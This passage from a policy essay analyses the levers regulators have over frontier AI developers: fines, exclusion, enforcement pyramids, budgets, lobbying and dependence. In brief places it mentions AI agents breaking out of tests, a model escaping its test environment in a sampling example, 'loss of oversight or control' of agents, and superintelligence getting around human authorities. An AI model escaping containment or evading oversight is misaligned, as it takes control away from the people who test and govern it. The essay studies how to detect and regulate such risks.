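where *p* is the probability of punishment and *f* is its size. A 10% chance of a €10 million fine deters such a person as much as a certain fine of €1 million. Becker drew the conclusion that a state can save money on detection by catching fewer offenders and fining them more. That works only while it can keep raising the fine, and the AI Act has a ceiling.

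For a hypothetical developer with a yearly turnover of €36.5 billion, the maximum fine of 3% would be €1.095 billion, or about 11 days of turnover.

Suppose the EU accounts for a quarter of the developer's turnover, or €25 million a day, and a new model would raise sales there by 40%. Keeping the model out of the EU would then cost the developer €10 million a day in lost sales, which would add up to the maximum fine after about 110 days. If the Commission could exclude all the developer's models, the developer would lose €25 million a day and reach the same total in 44 days.

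The maximum fine is also far from certain. If there is a 20% chance of the maximum fine and an 80% chance of no fine, the expected fine is €219 million, or about two days of the developer's turnover. The developer earns that much from the new model in the EU in 22 days. So if compliance meant delaying the launch by two months, a developer that considered only these numbers would launch and risk the fine.

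The example compares the fine with lost turnover, but a fine comes straight out of profit, while a company that loses sales also saves the cost of serving those customers. If each euro of sales costs 50 cents to supply, exclusion takes about 22 days to hurt as much as the maximum fine. The example also leaves out growth. Article 101 uses the previous year's turnover, so if the company has since doubled in size, the 11 days shrink to five and a half.

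Some customers will buy the model later, which makes a delay cheaper than the example assumes, while others will sign a long contract with a rival, which makes it more expensive. The calculation also leaves out the developer's reputation, legal costs and the chance that another government will copy the decision. It assumes that managers will break the law whenever that is cheaper than complying, but many will not, and a company's lawyers may refuse to approve such a plan whatever the expected fine.

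The American penalties seem too small to give a developer much reason to delay a launch. A company with a yearly revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The state laws probably work instead by making developers put their safety promises in writing, where journalists, investors and courts can compare them with what the developers do.

The Commission cannot raise the 3% ceiling, but it can raise *p*, the chance of the maximum fine, by hiring people who can find and prove a breach. If *p* rose from 20% to 60% in the example, the expected fine would equal 66 days of the new model's EU sales, and the two-month delay would cost slightly less.

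### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, before the AI Act existed, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It found that OpenAI had no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train the model behind ChatGPT, gave the people concerned too little information, and did not check users' ages. The order was based on privacy law and did not address whether the model was dangerous in other ways.

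OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day of the Garante's order. In April the Garante listed what the company had to do to get the order lifted. OpenAI expanded its privacy notices, gave people a form to object to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. The service returned on 28 April, four weeks after the block.

The Garante's order easily passes Dahl's test of power, because OpenAI had no plan to leave Italy beforehand. But the regulator's power was limited in scope, since OpenAI changed forms and notices and then restored much the same model to Italian users.

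The Garante did not fine OpenAI until December 2024, almost 21 months after the block. It set the fine at €15 million and ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the decision disproportionate and appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

The case supports the idea that exclusion works faster than a fine, but lost sales can hardly explain why. OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue during the period concerned, which puts that revenue at a little over €750,000. Losing four weeks of it would have cost the company almost nothing. OpenAI more likely responded quickly because other European authorities were starting to ask the same questions, and in April they set up a joint task force on ChatGPT. If so, the influence of a small country's restriction depends largely on whether larger countries might follow it.

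Privacy law also gave the Garante an advantage that an AI safety regulator would lack, because the Garante could tell what was missing from a privacy notice by reading it. An authority usually has to test a model to show that it is too dangerous to sell.

### The enforcement pyramid

Becker's formula treats each offence separately, but regulators and large companies deal with each other for years. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite based their theory in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) on this long relationship, and pictured enforcement as a pyramid. At the bottom, where most cases should end, the regulator persuades. If persuasion fails, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then a civil penalty, then a criminal one. At the top, it suspends the company's licence and then revokes it.

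They argue for starting at the bottom because persuasion costs little and many managers want to obey the law. A regulator that treats them all as cheats may lose their goodwill and get less information from them. They argue for having a top because some managers will cooperate only if refusing is worse, though a regulator that can put a company out of business rarely needs to mention that power.

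The steps in between matter as well. A regulator whose only power is to ban a product can't plausibly use it over a late report. The company knows this, so the regulator has no credible way to deter small breaches. With a series of steps, it can always threaten the next one.

The Commission's powers fit this scheme fairly well up to the last step. It can start with a structured dialogue, then demand information, then evaluate the model, and then request changes to it. Since AI agents broke out of tests in 2026, it has approached OpenAI and Anthropic with its own requests. The last step is weak because the penalty for refusing a recall request is a fine. The American states have only a disclosure duty and a small penalty, while China's regulator can start near the top of the scheme by intervening in the launch itself.

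Frontier models fit the theory less well than the factories and nursing homes that these authors studied. Moving up the pyramid takes time. If the dialogue takes three weeks, the demand for information four weeks, the evaluation eight weeks and the argument over the requested changes three weeks, the Commission reaches a decision after 18 weeks. A developer that releases a new model every four months will have replaced the disputed one by then. The steps also depend on the regulator being able to recover from being too gentle at first, which it cannot do once thousands of people have copied an open-weight model.

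The pyramid's preference for starting with the mildest measures is only a presumption, and an authority that faces a serious danger can start higher up. But this works only if the authority recognises the danger early and its strongest measure is effective before a model is released.

### The British clause

Britain has almost no escalating sanctions for frontier models. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, pointed out that British regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor block those that pose an unacceptable risk. The laws that might apply do so mainly after a system is deployed, and they hold its users responsible more than its designers. The committee wanted a new AI bill and a single regulator.

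Some Members of Parliament had already tried to give ministers the power to shut down a data centre or an AI system that posed a catastrophic risk. In May, Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* described their amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed it, with support from 11 MPs and the campaign group ControlAI. Operators would have had to install shutdown equipment and practise using it, and they could have challenged an order in the High Court. The power would have covered only computers in Britain, so a minister could not have used it to shut down a model running in Virginia.

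The government did not endorse that amendment. In September Sobel introduced a separate bill, again drafted by ControlAI, to ban the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage national security by neutralising or getting around human authorities. That definition would cover systems far more capable than a typical new release, and bills from individual MPs seldom become law without the government's support.

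*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that ministers were meanwhile exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security. In a speech on 12 October, Narayan, the AI minister, promised amendments on reporting and reviewing serious AI incidents and near misses, not on restricting access (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). The government tabled its clause on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause is meant to help officials learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and detailed regulations will follow after consultation with industry.

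Commentators read the clause in opposite ways. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion article, argues that the clause gives ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems, make them run tests and punish those that refuse. Smith says it could reach developers anywhere in the world, because a developer might count as a critical supplier if a British energy company or data centre used its model. She also objects that the government introduced such a large power at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left Parliament little time to examine it.

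Jack Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, thinks the clause does too little. He writes in *Cyber security* (Miller) that it would let the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all, which is less than Narayan's speech had seemed to promise. Miller also recounts that when the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

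Smith opposes the clause and Miller sells monitoring, so each has a reason to stress the points they do. They could also both be partly right, because much depends on regulations that nobody has written yet. But by Miller's account the clause applies only after an incident, so it would not normally give officials a say over a launch. It might if an agent escaped during testing, before the model was on sale, but even then officials could only obtain information, and the developer would still decide whether to release the model. On 1 December, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still called the bill "upcoming".

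### The committee's two missing powers

*Guardrails for growth*, the Commons committee report of 18 November, identifies ten gaps, including that Britain has no statutory right of access to models and no power to restrict or halt their deployment.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release or hear about an incident. President Trump had recently interrupted AISI's work by asking companies to keep new models from British testers, though the work had resumed by the time of Narayan's speech. A statutory right of access would have given the companies a legal reason to refuse his request, but it would also have left them facing conflicting demands from two governments.

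The committee's concern about the power to stop a model is what happens when AISI and the company disagree about whether it is safe. At present the company's view prevails. Developers told the MPs that they would not release an unsafe model, but according to the Society for Computers & Law's summary of the evidence, companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. Under the committee's proposals, developers of high-risk systems would have to substantiate their safety claims and give independent evaluators real access. A significant change in a model's capabilities, safeguards or use would lead to a new assessment, which matters because developers often update models after launch. Companies would also have a right to challenge the limits.

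This would give Britain's regulator all the powers in the EU's list and a stronger one, the power to prohibit a deployment outright. The main objection is that Britain is a small market. Suppose it brings in 4% of a developer's turnover and, as in the EU example, a new model adds 40% to sales there. Excluding the model for 100 days would cost the developer about 1.6 days of turnover, so it might prefer to leave Britain out of the launch. The committee acknowledges that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and outside British jurisdiction.

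Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. She blames regulatory friction, which may explain part of this. But Britain has no frontier AI law, so its 7% must come from other laws, such as those on data protection, or from commercial choices. The four-point difference between the UK and the EU is at most an indication of the effect of the EU's additional rules, because many other differences between the two markets could account for it.

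The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session. The government normally has two months to reply to a committee report, so its answer is due in January 2027. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. He also called for an international agreement that would let independent experts check how developers manage risks.

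## Money, staff and computing resources

A regulator with all the powers that the Commons committee proposed would still need engineers to test models, computers to run the tests on and lawyers to defend its decisions. Regulatory capacity is the staff, money, information and technical means with which a public authority can use its powers. Martin Lodge and Kai Wegrich, who study public administration, divide it into four kinds in *The Problem-solving Capacity of the Modern State* (2014):

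- Delivery capacity is the ability to get a job done, such as finishing the tests on a new model before its release date.
- Coordination capacity is the ability to make separate bodies work together. If a spy agency and a testing institute both examine a model's hacking skills, someone has to check that they have the same version and that somebody else is examining its knowledge of biology.
- Oversight capacity is the ability to monitor and control what others do, for instance by checking that a developer has installed the filter it promised.
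- Analytical capacity is the ability to work out what the evidence means. If a model breaks into a test network in three attempts out of ten, analysts have to judge what that implies for a hospital with old software.

A government body's staffing does not always match its legal powers. CAISI has analysts but cannot compel developers to act, while the EU's AI Office has legal oversight powers but may lack the staff to use them.

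### What the public bodies have

| Body | Budget | Staff | Computing and outside help | Pay for technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (now CAISSI), US | $10 million a year; $27 million requested for 2027 | 93 posts in all of NIST's AI work; 34 more requested for CAISI | $1.8 million for equipment in the 2027 request | Mostly $143,913 or $169,279 in the posts requested |
| AISI, UK | About £66 million a year (2025), plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | Priority access to publicly funded supercomputers | About £65,000 to £145,000 (2025) |
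| AI Office, EU | Part of the budget of its parent department, DG CONNECT | More than 140, with over 40 in the AI safety unit | Tender of about €9 million for outside technical help (2025) | EU scales for officials and contract staff |

The 2025 figures for AISI come from its own website and job advertisements. They are consistent with ABC News's report that CAISI's allocation is about an eighth of AISI's annual budget.

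Budget figures for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) vary with what people count. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in the 2026 financial year, according to Federal Budget IQ. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST lists a base of $11 million for the centre and requests $16 million more, which makes $27 million. *NIST Budget Update*, by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026), gives the new total as $28 million. IFP, a Washington think tank, also counts part of a government technology loan and reaches about $15 million for 2026. It estimates that even a minimal version of the centre needs $26 million a year. Representative Obernolte, who wants to write the centre into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

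The administration asked for this increase in a budget that would cut NIST's total funding from $1.85 billion to $854 million. About two-thirds of the cut comes from ending one-off projects that Congress had added, but many of NIST's laboratories would also lose money. The administration therefore prioritised CAISI in its request, but the House and Senate were still working on the 2027 budget in June, and the centre's allocation was still $10 million in November.

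The European Commission's AI Office has 71 people in the two units that deal with compliance and with the risks of advanced models, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 contract posts for 2027, but the Commission may postpone or cancel the hiring, depending on the budget.

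Developers spend far more than CAISI or AISI. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, or about $37 million a day. The figure comes from unaudited accounts shown to shareholders, and the company has grown a great deal since. At that rate, CAISI's yearly allocation would have paid for about six and a half hours of OpenAI's research and development, and AISI's budget, roughly eight times as large, for a little over two days. Audited accounts for Alphabet, Google's parent, show $49 billion of research and development spending in 2024, though much of that had nothing to do with frontier models.

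These comparisons exaggerate the gap, because a tester doesn't have to train a model to examine it. The gap in pay matters more directly, since developers and testers compete for the same people. Frontier developers commonly advertise base salaries above $300,000, plus shares. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has nevertheless attracted strong technical staff on lower pay. The AI Office has had more trouble hiring. Two rounds of recruitment yielded 27 technology specialists, according to *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, by the newsletter Transformer.

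### More tests, better evidence

Money gives a developer or an authority better evidence about a model partly by paying for more test runs. Suppose a model does something dangerous, such as breaking out of its test environment, in one run out of 1,000. The chance that testers see this at least once in *n* runs is

*P* = 1 − 0.999^*n*

The chance of finding the danger is about 18% with 200 runs and about 95% with 3,000. If each run costs $100 in computing, the smaller test costs $20,000 and the larger one $300,000. Thirty of the larger tests would cost $9 million, nearly all of CAISI's allocation, leaving little for salaries. A developer could easily afford them, and would then know about a danger that the authority had probably missed with the smaller test.

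Skilled staff can replace some of this money, because an expert who knows where a model is likely to fail needs fewer runs than someone testing at random. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release.

A bigger budget would also let CAISI report on more models. NIST expected it to publish four evaluation reports in 2027 without the increase and eight with it, rising to five and 12 by 2029. Of the $16 million, $5 million was for research and for publishing evaluations, but White House officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing them, and more money would not reverse that instruction.

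An authority that lacks computing resources may accept them from the companies it tests. According to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), Britain's October budget gave £165 million to a new biosecurity initiative, which also gets up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits probably cost the companies less than their stated value, but they are still a large contribution from two companies whose models the British government tests. AISI's own additional £120 million comes from public funds.

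### Going to court

A company that can afford a long lawsuit can make a rule expensive to enforce, even if the company eventually loses. One big case may use so much of a small regulator's annual legal budget that the regulator settles for less than the law allows.

Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which dealt mainly with discrimination in automated decisions. The state rewrote the law before any court ruled. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

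The suits may have hastened the change, but they probably did not cause it alone. Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it, and the legislature had already postponed it. The episode is also a poor test of the power of private wealth, because the Justice Department sided with xAI.

### Lobbying and the 2026 elections

American companies must disclose what they spend on lobbying Congress and federal agencies, and they compile the figures themselves. OpenAI's reported spending rose from $1.76 million in 2024 to about $3 million in 2025, and Anthropic's rose from $720,000 to slightly more than $3 million. Meta, which has many other interests in Washington, reported about $26 million for 2025.

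Election spending was much larger. Two networks of political committees took opposite sides in the midterms of November 2026. Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president and the investor Marc Andreessen, wants light federal rules. Public First, which Anthropic backs in part, wants stricter ones. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) gives these totals:

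| Network | Spending | Candidates backed | Candidates elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41, with two races still uncalled |
| Public First | More than $63 million, by its own count | 17 | 10 |

Only part of this money came from the companies themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First's network. Anthropic itself gave millions to a linked non-profit on condition that it did not use the money for elections, according to Arab48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026), which relays an analysis by The Intercept. Such a gift may still free other money for campaigning.

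Leading the Future's better success rate shows little, because many of its candidates had safe seats. A contested Democratic primary in Manhattan is more informative. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost it after Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. In South Carolina, a Republican candidate for the Senate lost a safe seat despite more than $4.1 million from Leading the Future.

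The spending became unpopular. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to back a candidate supported by AI political committees. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries but only about $8.5 million in the period The Intercept examined before the general election. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) connects the committees' change of tactics to a backlash in both parties.

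Public First's allies won important seats. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and a co-author of Colorado's original AI law will both enter the House of Representatives. Their votes may matter more to developers than the number of winners on either side, because Congress could decide whether state AI laws survive.

### The fight over state laws

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. A federal law that preempted state AI rules could remove the reporting duties and penalties in California and New York. A developer would also no longer have to fight bills in 50 legislatures. The industry says it wants preemption for the sake of consistency. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that conflicting rules are hardest on small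 companies.

That argument is reasonable, but CCIA's main number for it is weak. The association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The calculation depends on the association's own assumptions.

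Supporters of federal preemption of state AI laws have mostly lost in Congress and made more progress through the president. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat some state rules as already preempted. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to do this.

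The White House also intervened in Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican, had proposed a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers. The bill passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then told a state Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. The bill seems more likely to have failed because of the president's position than because of spending in Utah, although technology billionaires have also spent heavily to win his favour.

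The leading bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The original text would bar states from placing new obligations on these developers for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. After the elections gave Democrats both houses of Congress, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed by the beginning of December, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

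As of 2 December, Congress had passed no general preemption of state AI laws. A federal minimum standard would probably disappoint companies that want a single standard, because states could still set stricter rules. Trahan had published only an outline of her changes, so it was not yet clear who would decide whether a state law was stricter.

### When influence becomes capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is steered toward the regulated industry's interest and away from the public's. In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. Unequal stakes explain much of this. If a rule earns five companies $20 million each and costs 100 million people $1 each, the companies will each pay lobbyists to get it, but hardly any of the people will write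 to their representative about it.

Stigler argued that regulatory capture can also produce more regulation, because an expensive licence keeps out small rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of pursuing capture by frightening people about AI. The company's support for stricter rules is consistent with Sacks's accusation, but also with a sincere belief that the models are dangerous.

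Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), set a standard of proof for claims that an industry has captured its regulator. A critic has to say what the public interest required and show that regulation moved away from it and toward the industry's interest. The critic also has to show that the industry intended this shift and acted in a way that could plausibly have caused it.

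The effects of SB 53 give Sacks's accusation little support. Anthropic endorsed the law, but it costs Anthropic money and largely spares start-ups because of its revenue threshold. In the campaign for preemption, by contrast, companies openly want a national rule that replaces state laws, but there is no statute to cite as evidence of capture. Even if Congress passed one, critics would still have to show that it served the public worse than the state laws it replaced.

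Before the election committees existed, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The interviews covered which outcomes would amount to regulatory capture and how companies might bring them about. The experts mainly feared that industry influence would leave AI unregulated or weakly regulated, or make regulation favour some goals too much over others. The channels of influence they described were agenda-setting (15 experts), advocacy (13), the capture of academic research (10), the management of information (9), and status and the capture of the media (7 each).

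These counts show what a small group of experts had noticed, not how often companies used a channel or whether it worked. The 2026 spending is later evidence of advocacy, and firmer because much of it appears in official filings, but the elections also suggest that visible spending can turn voters against the spender.

### Fannie Mae and its regulator

The American mortgage company Fannie Mae is an older case with better evidence of intent. Congress chartered it to buy home loans from banks, and in 1992 created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to supervise Fannie Mae and its rival Freddie Mac. The two companies paid OFHEO's costs through a levy, but OFHEO could spend the money only after Congress approved its budget each year. The main banking regulators did not need that approval.

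Fannie Mae therefore had a reason to lobby the legislators who set its regulator's budget. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent more than $164 million on lobbying from 1999 to 2008, according to the official inquiry into the financial crisis. OFHEO reported in 2006 that, while it was investigating Fannie Mae's accounts, the company's lobbyists tried to get Congress to withhold part of OFHEO's budget until the agency had a new director.

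OFHEO still published damaging findings in September 2004. Fannie Mae's chief executive left that December, and in 2006 the company agreed to pay a $400 million penalty. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the evidence of intent is strong, but the effect was incomplete because the regulator did act, though late. OFHEO also lacked the legal powers of a bank regulator. At the end of July 2008, Congress replaced it with an agency whose levy does not need yearly approval, and that September the government had to take control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

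The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) depends on yearly votes in Congress for its funding and has no levy to draw on. So far OpenAI has used its influence to ask for CAISI to be better funded, but a developer could press Congress to cut that funding if CAISI's work began to cost the developer money.

### Does the richer side win?

The side with the larger budget does not always win. Bores lost his race for Congress and Fannie Mae's chief executive lost his job, though each had the larger budget on his side. No legislature is likely to match developers' spending, but that does not mean developers will win almost every dispute with a testing institute. How much the gap in spending matters depends largely on who has to produce the evidence.

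A company that wants to sell a new drug in the US has to pay for the trials that show it is safe and effective. It also pays the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a fee, which was more than $4 million in 2025 for an application with clinical data. The FDA still needs a large expert staff, but it does not have to outspend the company to learn about the drug.

Under this arrangement, the developer in the earlier example would pay $300,000 for the 3,000 runs and hand over complete records. The authority could spend $20,000 repeating 200 of the runs, and refuse consent if the records were incomplete or its own results differed greatly. To stop the developer from choosing flattering tests, the authority would have to specify the tests in advance, which takes skilled staff but much less computing. The developer has a strong reason to cooperate only if it needs the authority's consent, so CAISI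 could not use this method with its present powers.

A regulator funded by industry fees may have to accept review deadlines in return. The FDA did so when Congress introduced drug fees in 1992. Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. Frontier developers release models every few months, so they would probably ask for much shorter deadlines than drug companies do.

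## Dependence: what each side needs from the other

An authority without the Food and Drug Administration's gatekeeping power may still control something a developer needs, such as a contract or an export licence. Developers also control things that governments need, including the models themselves.

The American sociologist Richard Emerson built a theory of power on such needs in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). His principle is

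*P*(A over B) = *D*(B on A)

A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. Dependence rises with how much B wants what A controls, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere, taking into account the money and effort of switching. A developer that badly wants a government contract and has few other customers depends heavily on that government. If many private customers want the same model, the developer depends on the government much less, even though the contract is worth as much as before.

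Emerson defines power as the resistance A could overcome if it tried, so A can have power without using it. His principle helps predict what an authority could get from a developer, and Dahl's test shows whether the authority got it.

Emerson illustrates the principle with two children who have only each other to play with. They depend on each other equally and will probably take turns choosing the game. Then another child moves in nearby and makes friends with A but not with B. A now has an alternative and B does not, so A starts to get his way more often, although B has done nothing different. Emerson thought such unequal relations were unstable, because the stronger side tends to use its advantage and the weaker side then looks for a way out. He identified four:

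- Withdrawal: B comes to want less of what A controls, for instance by losing interest in playing.
- Alternatives: B finds another source, such as a new friend.
- Status: B makes A value the relationship more, often by giving A recognition, which can cost little and please a great deal.
- Coalition: B joins with others who deal with A, so that A faces them as a group.

He distinguished these from "cost reduction", in which B learns to mind A's demands less and so feels better, but remains as dependent on A as before.

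### Companies, ministers and investment

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied the idea to organisations in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They pointed out that a resource can be critical even if an organisation spends very little on it. Electricity is a small part of most offices' costs, but they would have to close without it. Dependence also grows when a resource has few suppliers and when those suppliers can choose who gets it. A testing institute depends on developers in all these ways for access to unreleased models. The access may cost the institute nothing, but it cannot test a model before release without it, and each model has only one supplier, which can usually refuse.

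Pfeffer and Salancik expected managers to work hard to reduce dependence, for example by buying a supplier or lobbying whoever sets the rules. Anthropic's use of chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia fits this, though price and availability could also explain it.

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that governments depend on business more generally, because market economies leave decisions about investment and jobs to companies. Voters blame the government when those decisions turn out badly, but officials cannot order a company to invest. They have to offer inducements, and they consider how business will react before they propose a rule. Lindblom called this the "privileged position of business", and companies have it even if they don't lobby. For example, a minister who hopes for a new data centre may drop a testing requirement before any developer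 has objected to it.

David Vogel, another political scientist, objected in 1987 that business loses too often for this to be a fixed advantage. Around 1970, Congress passed a series of environmental and consumer laws that large companies had opposed. The threat to invest elsewhere also varies in strength. A developer could leave Britain out of a launch without losing much, but an American developer could hardly abandon the United States. Lindblom's argument therefore seems stronger for Britain than for the United States.

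### What each side controls

| Who needs it | What they need | Who controls it | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities | Access to a model before release | Its developer | None for that model |
| Authorities | Technical knowledge | Mostly developers' staff | Public testers, academics, private evaluators |
| Authorities | Help with cyber defence | Developers of the strongest models | Rival developers; weaker or older models |
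| Authorities | Investment and growth | Developers and their investors | Other industries, slowly |
| Developers | Markets | Governments that can exclude products or restrict exports | Other countries, few of them as large as the US |
| Developers | Chips | A few suppliers, and governments that control exports | Several designers, but few advanced factories |
| Developers | Electricity | Utilities and planning authorities | Other sites, or their own generators |
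| Developers | Government contracts | Individual departments | Private customers |
| Developers | Approval of corporate changes | State officials and courts | Moving to another state, which is slow and may need consent |

Some of these needs have grown as the models have improved. Two British government pilots used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. A government that defends its networks this way has a reason to stay on good terms with developers whose releases it may want to delay.

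Developers depend on regulators most clearly for access to foreign markets, because no developer can replace all of its foreign users. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the June 2026 export-control order against two Anthropic models covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States.

The table makes the authorities look stronger than they are, because no single body controls everything developers need. A planning office can hold up a data centre but has no reason to care about a model's test results. CAISSI (formerly CAISI), which does care about them, controls nothing in the table that developers need.

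### AISI's lost access in September 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, AISI had not tested the model, and this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

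AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, gave a calmer account in a letter to the chair of the Commons business committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to the model, and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Anthropic also said the model was available only to certain American organisations. Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV Profit, said that Anthropic had given AISI no explanation. These accounts could both be true, since Anthropic could have told AISI who was excluded without saying why.

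The problem grew on 22 September, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had wanted these models tested in the United States first, and Politico reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* quotes a senior US official, who justified the request by saying that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the official also said that the White House wanted to make American systems secure before partners received the models.

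This makes some sense, because if a model can find weaknesses in government networks, as few people as possible should have it before the weaknesses are fixed. But Britain is a close intelligence partner, and its testers might find a danger that the Americans had missed. The claim about every new model is also hard to reconcile with AISI's early test of Astra, unless the American review of Astra had already finished.

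LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the American request. That may be true, but the request Politico reported concerned models launched three weeks later. Either way, the case shows that AISI depends on a developer, and if Anthropic was following a request, it shows that AISI depends on the White House too.

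In the later episode, AISI depended on the developers for models, and the developers in turn depended on the US government for much more, including permission to serve foreigners. The White House could therefore cut off AISI's access to models even though it had no authority over AISI. AISI had little leverage of its own because, although its tests help developers find weaknesses, developers can get similar help from CAISI and private evaluators.

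Access returned 17 days after the Politico report, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. In his speech on 12 October, Narayan, the AI minister, said that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that when asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

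### Britain's ways out

Withdrawal would mean relying less on early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI could put more effort into helping British testing companies and into research on neglected problems, such as how to identify and trace AI agents. Several other national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations. This work would keep AISI useful during another interruption, but ministers would not learn from it whether next month's model could hack into a hospital. AISI could test a widely released model on launch day like any other customer. However, it could not test a model like Mythos 5.1, which only selected American organisations can use, and early access matters most for such models.

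Regulators have few alternatives because each developer controls access to its own unreleased models. AISI's test of Astra was valuable but could not show what Mythos 5.1 would do. Narayan argues that Britain should develop more technology itself. That would help in the long run, though a domestic frontier developer would need huge investment and might resist testing as much as an American one. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American.

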